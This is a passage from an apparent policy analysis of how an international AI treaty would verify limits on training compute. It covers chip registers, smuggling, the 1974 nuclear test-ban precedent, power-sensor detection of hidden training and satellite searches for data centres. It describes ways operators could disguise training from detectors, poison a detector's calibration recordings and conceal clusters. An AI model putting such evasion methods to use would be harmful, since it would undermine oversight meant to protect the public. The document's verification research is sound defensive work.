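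They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If that trend continued to the training runs of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be about 350-fold. Most of the measured progress may therefore have come from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data, and the benefits of both grew as developers used more compute.

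A compute limit might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, because some improvements help only in large training runs and researchers may not even notice them in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms eventually stop helping if compute stops growing. It also suggests, less reassuringly, that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best in large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Under a limit, researchers would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work best in small runs, unless restrictions on research stopped them.

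The MIRI limits are also large compared with the training runs in this study. Gundlach and colleagues found the slow progress in runs of around 10^16 FLOP, and their extrapolated 350-fold advantage applies at about 10^22, where the draft only begins monitoring. A developer working just under 10^24 would already benefit from using the transformer at large scale. The extrapolation is also uncertain. Ho points out that none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, and that the study did not test better data or post-training.

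Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better designs cut it by 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they think careful selection of data may matter less for big models. But two developers can train on the same number of tokens and get very different models, so inspectors would have to look at the data as well as count tokens. The MIRI draft would let them do this for monitored runs.

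### Gains that the training count misses

Ho noted in 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data is one likely reason. Developers can also strengthen a model after the training run covered by the 6 × N × D formula, or by means that don't count as training.

"Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers made them using reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though the models cost much more to run. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

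The MIRI draft counts further training of an existing model and caps each run at 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to add up successive runs on the same model, or a developer could do ten runs just below the cap. Newer training methods also need less compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from detailed feedback on its own answers, matches the results of reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times less compute. If that held for the largest models, a developer could achieve with 10^23 FLOP what would otherwise take 10^24 to 10^25.

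When a model learns from a stronger one, the count for the new model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could come close to DeepSeek-V3's capabilities with about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the banned amount. The ratio comes from a small model from 2019 and may not apply to current ones.

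A treaty could require developers to count the teacher's compute toward the total for a distilled model. But AI-written text is now all over the internet, so the total for almost any new model would include part of the compute used to train GPT-4 or its successors. Distillation is a smaller problem for a ban on superintelligence than for a ban on precursors, because it can't make a model more capable than the best existing teacher.

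Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so the compute used to run it doesn't count as training compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the two as roughly interchangeable on hard reasoning tasks. A state could train a model with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, then let it reason for hours or run thousands of copies. Barnett thinks inspectors might have to monitor this use as well, but notes that a dangerous amount of it may require the large clusters they would already be watching.

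That safeguard weakens as models become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, cites Epoch AI research suggesting that the price of running a model at a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Excluding those effects, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

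The MIRI draft addresses drift through repeated testing. The treaty's technical body could test new models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see what that much compute now achieves, and adjust the limits. Its director-general could make an urgent change immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Like all capability tests, these could miss abilities. They would also reveal little about secret improvements, because monitored runs could use only approved techniques and a developer with a better method would have a strong incentive to leave it out of them.

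### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine recount that the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the higher limit was adopted mainly because it hardly affected the American weapons programme.

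Neither side could measure the other's yields directly. Seismic stations abroad recorded the waves from an explosion, and analysts calculated a magnitude and converted it into a yield with a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The United States had fitted A and B to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, but the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore looked bigger if it went off in Kazakhstan. American scientists already knew about this kind of bias. In 1965 they had set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

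In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel accepted that estimates of the size of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the explosions. Because the formula is logarithmic, if the full bias were as big as Longshot's, a factor of 3.75, half the correction would leave a factor of about 1.9, and a legal 150-kiloton test would look like 290 kilotons.

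Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh argued that the accusations were wrong and arose because differences between the test sites had not been properly allowed for.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reached a similar conclusion. It reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If both countries tested up to the limit without exceeding it, random error alone would produce some estimates above it.

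Officials also misunderstood the random error. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But there was less than one chance in 40 that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less, and a cheating state could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

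The best remedy was to calibrate the formula with explosions of known yield at each site. Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange such data only after ratification, but senators hesitated to ratify it because they doubted the measurements. The exchange took place in June 1988. Later that year, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured a test at each country's site. In Nevada, the on-site method that the US government preferred gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American bomb, apparently over the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140.

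The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations, which opposed further limits on testing, exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban.

An AI treaty could run into similar trouble if one country used its own models to estimate what a rival could achieve with a given amount of compute. To calibrate, the two sides could each train a few models with an agreed amount of compute and test them together. They would do better to start when they sign the treaty, because the 1974 treaty postponed the exchange of data until ratification, and doubts about the data then delayed ratification. But each side would have to reveal how efficient its training methods are, and companies would guard that information much more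 closely than governments guarded the yields of a few old tests.

The comparison with the 1974 treaty fails in two ways. The treaty limited the yield of nuclear tests, and errors in converting seismic readings to yield led to false accusations. The MIRI draft limits compute, so errors in converting compute to capability would more likely give false reassurance about a model that was within the limit but stronger than expected. Physicists could also check a yield by analysing radioactive debris, whereas inspectors have no equivalent check for capability because their tests can establish only a minimum.

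The rock under Kazakhstan doesn't change from year to year, so a calibration between seismic readings and explosive yield stays valid. The relationship between training compute and capability can shift within months, and developers are working hard to shift it. A Soviet planner could not predict whether seismic readings would overstate or understate the yield of a large test, but a developer can test its model in private and learn that it is far more capable than the official conversion from compute would indicate.

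The Nixon and Ford administrations could accept uncertain measurements because one test somewhat above the limit would have given the Soviet Union little military advantage. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence could not be as tolerant, because they believe a single model could cause a catastrophe.

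## Counting AI chips and checking what they are used for

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training compute only if they know where the AI chips are and what those chips are computing. Counting chips is mostly bookkeeping backed by site visits, and states could start soon. Checking what chips do is harder, because the same machine can answer customers' questions and train a new model on the same day.

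### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmakers print the circuits of AI chips on silicon discs, using lithography machines that work with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML is the only supplier of these machines and ships a few dozen a year. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. In 2025 most AI processors came from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run.

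The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory on a common base. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates this step too, with no rival of similar scale. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the tested chips into servers and ship them to data centres.

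Inspectors could count at every stage of production, but some counts would be more useful than others. Deliveries of lithography machines indicate how many chips a country could make in future. Counting silicon wafers gives only a rough figure, because some of the processors on each wafer are faulty. The packaging plant is probably the best place to start a register, since that is where a complete AI chip first exists. Inspectors could then check the register against memory deliveries. Each H100 has five stacks of memory, so if memory makers had delivered five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant had reported 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the memory for another 100,000.

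The same factories also make phone chips, but AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation at a declared site. Production would stop at any plant where inspectors could not track the chips.

Few companies sell AI chips, and a few large customers own most of them. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total it counted. Google came second with 976,000. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by then, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Inspectors with access to the records of about ten companies could therefore account for most of the chips.

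China's own production is the main exception. Huawei shipped only 132,000 H100-equivalents in that quarter, about 3 per cent of the total. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies American controls on chipmaking equipment and poor software for Chinese chips as obstacles to further growth. Western suppliers have no sales records for these chips, so other governments would have to trust Chinese records or send inspectors into Chinese factories.

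### What smuggling shows about the records

American export controls already require sellers to keep certain chips out of China, but smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an April 2026 estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute.

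Customs records suggest a large illegal trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling. Treaty inspectors would look for the same kind of mismatch between two sets of records.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American criminal cases in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the US Justice Department in November 2026 to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of diversion. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

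A chip can also stay at its recorded location and still serve someone else. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two Nvidia customers based in California have Chinese owners. A register that recorded only addresses would list their chips as American. Renting chips over the internet creates a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

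Smuggling under export controls is only a partial guide to cheating under a treaty. China never agreed to the American controls and has little reason to enforce them, whereas a treaty would require it to search its own territory. But the smuggled chips would still be in China when the treaty began, and their owners would be reluctant to report themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest paying people to hand chips over or move them to monitored sites. An amnesty would probably be necessary too.

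### Balancing the books

Chip accounting comes down to a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the size limit, listing the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Under a more detailed plan in the same document, authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would take up to two years to find the rest.

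Inspectors could check the declared chips by sampling. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register were missing or fake, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Chips are easier to check than nuclear material because they are separate objects that inspectors can number and test, whereas plutonium dissolved in a reprocessing plant's tanks is difficult to measure exactly. But sampling the register cannot reveal chips that their owners never declared, so inspectors need production records to find those.

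Outsiders can only estimate production because chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia sells from its revenue, which also includes some software and cloud services. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Inspectors with Nvidia's shipping records should make much better estimates, but unlike Epoch AI, they would face people trying to deceive them.

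Developers and cloud companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public information could trace 15.7 million to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to trace all but around a million of these.

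If inspectors did far better and lost track of only 1 per cent of the chips, 200,000 H100-equivalents would still be missing, worth about $6 billion at 2025 prices. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would do 8 × 10^19. They could exceed the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in three and a half hours and match the 10^26 FLOP of the largest training runs of 2025 in about two weeks. To keep the number of missing chips below 10,000, inspectors would have to lose track of fewer than one in 2,000.

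Some of the missing chips might be spread across universities and offices in thousands of small sets, and others might have burned out before anyone kept records of destruction. A state with a secret project could offer the same explanations, and inspectors might be unable to disprove them, much as Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons.

The same percentage error also becomes more dangerous as the stock grows. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued through 2026, the world would have about 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and a 1 per cent error would amount to 660,000 of them. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so better tracking of new chips can't make up for old ones that nobody has found.

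Counting in H100-equivalents complicates inspection further because the unit measures computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3, so a gap of 200,000 H100-equivalents might be only 87,000 chips. Inspectors would need to keep two totals, one of chips counted by serial number and one of computing power.

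Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will remain practical even if a treaty has to control smaller and smaller clusters, because few factories can make the chips. If tracking failed, states could close those factories.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft treaty's allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites comes with conditions. Owners could not network several such sets, move chips around to avoid inspectors, or use them for prohibited training. The limit follows from the treaty's FLOP thresholds and the speed of the chips:

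time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have usually used for training. Chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, so a developer might get 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, sixteen chips do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts requiring approval, and about five years to reach 10^24, where it bans training outright.

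Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent of top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On either assumption, somebody with 16 chips could secretly pass the lower threshold. The upper one would take so long that the owner would do better to buy newer chips and start again.

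The treaty's separate limit on further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, is easier to break. Sixteen chips could reach it in about six months at the slower speed, or ten weeks at the faster one. The weights of many strong models are public, so a small group could more plausibly do this than train a new model from scratch. The drafters think training on this scale probably poses little risk if the treaty also stops research into better methods.

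A lower limit would close some of these gaps, and the drafters mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possibility. But inspectors would then have to find many more owners. Few private individuals own as many as 16 such chips, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

The limit does much less to restrict running existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A legal, unmonitored set of chips can therefore run a large model all day, including for AI research the treaty forbids.

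### Six layers of verification

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to establish that the operator's declared work is genuine and permitted, and that the chips aren't also doing something else. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this. In a full version of the scheme, each layer could detect a violation independently, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

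| Layer | What inspectors would learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip ran, from records the chip signs itself | Exists in basic form, but states could probably break it |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running of declared work | How much work the chips did, and whether the declarations explain it | Promising tests on single chips and in simulation |
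| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what employees say | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Already operating |

The last three layers rely on people, and their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues designed the whole system to oversee thousands of chips working for months, which is far more compute than the MIRI draft's lower thresholds.

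### Telling training from inference

Training repeats a cycle that ends with updating the model's weights, and this step briefly lowers power use. Inference has no such step.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

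Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth disguise mixed small updates to a few added weights with long stretches of ordinary inference. The detector caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised that to at least 98 per cent.

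Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, achieved similar accuracy using readings that chips already report about themselves, but detection fell to 43 per cent against the best disguise. The method needs no new equipment, but it relies on software that the operator controls, so a cheating state could play back readings recorded while it was complying.

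A detector trained on known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by recording only the permitted work and treating anything unfamiliar as suspicious. In a day of tests on a single H200, this method caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test model had only 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector.

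The method depends on honest recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level using 340 five-second recordings. Adding 18 recordings of training, or 90 seconds' worth, made the detector miss every instance of one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would have had no sign of a problem, because false alarms did not increase and the detector still passed the obvious test of catching undisguised training. An operator who slipped such recordings in during setup could therefore hide this kind of training from months of later monitoring.

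Fitting a sensor to every chip would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter on a data centre's power supply would be enough. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes if the operator did not try to hide them. Only one of eight disguises worked well. It varied the amount of work in each training cycle enormously and hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

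These figures are encouraging because a secret project might not be able to tolerate such a penalty. But nobody has yet reported the same test at a real data centre, and the meter responds to any load with a regular cycle, whether or not it is training. Recognising training also does not show how much of it took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes as an open question how tightly such sensors can limit hidden computing.

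### Re-running work and accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator keeps the code, the data and copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the weights saved at its start, repeat the training on chips they trust and compare the result with the next saved copy. The results may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might invent records that pass the comparison, so inspectors would need further tests for forgeries.

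This shows that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors would therefore add up the chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compare the sum with the total available.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared uses account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours are enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the amount that the MIRI draft bans. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out a banned run.

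An operator can create a larger gap by understating how efficiently its chips run. If they work at 40 per cent of their top speed and it declares 35 per cent, an eighth of their work goes unrecorded. Power meters help because busier chips draw more current, but Baker and colleagues think these methods suit rules that allow for a fairly large error. A 5 per cent gap at this data centre would be acceptable for many years under a treaty that banned only runs of 10^27 FLOP, but for less than a week under the MIRI draft.

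### Restricting the network

Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical by restricting chips to slow connections. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Inference needs much less bandwidth because only text goes in and out. A hundred thousand tokens a second, at four bytes each, is less than half a megabyte a second. At that speed, sending one set of updates would take more than four days.

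Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors would not need to see any code. Inspectors would have to check that nobody added cables between groups. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken the restriction.

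A single group of 128 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could also reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months. The proposal would suit a treaty that banned only the largest runs, but to enforce the MIRI limits, inspectors would need smaller groups or a second check inside each one.

Network taps would record a random sample of the traffic between chips, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The fastest connections run through proprietary parts built into the same package as the chips, so tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Inspectors could not read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This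 would help inspectors detect undeclared work, but they would need other methods to decide whether declared work was allowed.

### Checks built into the chips

Many AI chips already have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job, listing the code, data and model used. This record would be more detailed than anything an outside sensor could provide.

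As with confidential computing, the suspected cheat has the chip in its own building and can attack it there. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in such security features in its own and AMD's products. Makers can't repair some flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could resist a state cheating in secret, after which manufacturers would have to build or refit the chips.

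Some designs would make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission from the verifier. A hidden data centre would then soon become useless. But whoever controlled the permissions could also shut down a rival's AI industry, so states would probably insist that several parties agree to any refusal.

### Resident inspectors and work that looks alike

Critics of chip monitoring object that permitted and prohibited work can look the same. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which is ordinary inference, and then a much shorter step adjusts its weights. The two steps can happen in different buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, the line between them may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

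The problem is worse when the prohibited work is inference. A model that helps a bank improve its software puts the same kind of load on the chips as one that helps a laboratory design a better training method, so inspectors would have to examine the text. AI companies already scan customers' conversations for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers every conversation would be much harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues considered this less urgent because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later make that view difficult to defend.

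Advocates again propose physical access. Inspectors who live near a data centre can count its chips, trace its cables and fit their own meters. They can also watch the operator make the recordings that Kimpson's method depends on, which would make the 90-second trick much harder. America's nuclear regulator already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. This approach would work with today's technology, but it needs a lot of people. If AI chips were spread across 300 sites, and each site needed an American and a Chinese inspector present day and night, the two countries would need about 3,000 inspectors to cover the shifts. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with a few hundred inspectors, partly because it also has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

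Physical access still doesn't reveal what a model is being asked to do. When inspectors can't tell, the draft treaty's cruder solution is to switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort because inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But a shutdown would also deprive people of AI services that the treaty is supposed to allow, so governments would be under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

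The reply is least convincing for military and intelligence data centres, because the draft's concessions to national security would make inspectors rely more on automated monitoring there, and researchers have not yet made that monitoring secure against a state.

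## Searching for undeclared data centres

Resident inspectors and power meters can only monitor sites that a state has declared. A covert project would keep its chips elsewhere, and other states would have to find the building before anyone could inspect it. Their chances of finding it depend mainly on how many chips it holds.

### Signs of a hidden cluster

An H100 draws 700 watts, and the servers, network equipment and cooling around it need power too. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per chip in all. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses about 1.5 kilowatts. Multiplying the per-chip figure by the number of chips gives the site's total power demand.

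| H100 chips | Power (megawatts) | Electricity per year (gigawatt-hours) | Ordinary sites with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.15 | about 1 | A mid-size business with refrigeration |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 9 to 13 | A large hospital, hotel or cold store |
| 10,000 | 10 to 15 | 88 to 131 | A paper mill or large university campus |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 | 880 to 1,300 | A small aluminium smelter |
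| 300,000 | 300 to 450 | 2,600 to 3,900 | A mid-size aluminium smelter |

Producing a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours, so 100,000 chips use as much electricity as a smelter making 60,000 to 90,000 tonnes a year.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site of a given computing capacity draws less power and is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. A hidden site with the later chips would need little more than a third of the power for the same computing capacity.

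Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need a row of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so that much cooling at such a small building is suspicious. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

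Large sites are also easy to spot during construction, when builders clear land, put up a substation and connect power lines. Teague and colleagues found that even a data centre on the seabed would be easy to spot, because its builders would need pressure vessels from a shipyard and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which other states can track. Teague and colleagues think such a site is less likely than a hidden one on land, mainly because hardware needs constant repairs during large training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

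A covert project therefore needs technicians and spare parts as well as researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people needed could fall as AI takes over more of the work. The chip purchases are also large. At 2025 prices, 100 H100s cost about $3 million, 10,000 cost $300 million and 100,000 cost $3 billion, excluding the building.

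Network traffic is a much weaker sign, because the updates that chips exchange during training stay inside the building. Outsiders could at most observe occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data.

### Satellites and electricity records

States monitor one another with their own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence tools, which arms control negotiators call national technical means. Satellites are the most useful for a first search because states can use them without permission from the country below. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. An AI treaty could include the same promise, which would make disguising a data centre a violation in itself.

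Civilian researchers already use satellite images to study data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a public directory, covered 75 sites in August 2026. According to the directory's *Methodology*, Epoch AI's analysts identify cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images, then check permits and sometimes thermal video from drones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company announcements and found that official construction timelines were unreliable. DataCentreNews UK reports that commercial satellites can also take thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

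The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held only 15 per cent of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026. Epoch's search misses obscure sites and many below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, even though most of their owners aren't trying to hide them.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, in which image-recognition software found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is concealing the site. If a state is trying to conceal one, they think other countries can't rule out a cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents,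 though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

The MIRI draft would ban training runs that need far fewer chips than the largest runs do. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 could do so in about four months. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest runs of 2025. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a ban on the largest runs than to enforcing the MIRI limits.

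Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. Most businesses use less power at night, whereas a training cluster draws nearly the same amount day and night. But so do paper mills, smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The records also belong to utilities, which a cheating government may control. Other countries can still see large transmission lines by satellite.

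Scher and colleagues would have inspectors investigate every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, beginning within ten days of the treaty's start. That is feasible for the largest sites. But if a big country had 300 of them and the visits counted towards the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspecting them all would take 15 years. So the parties would need to agree on a separate right to make these visits.

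### Money, messages and missing chips

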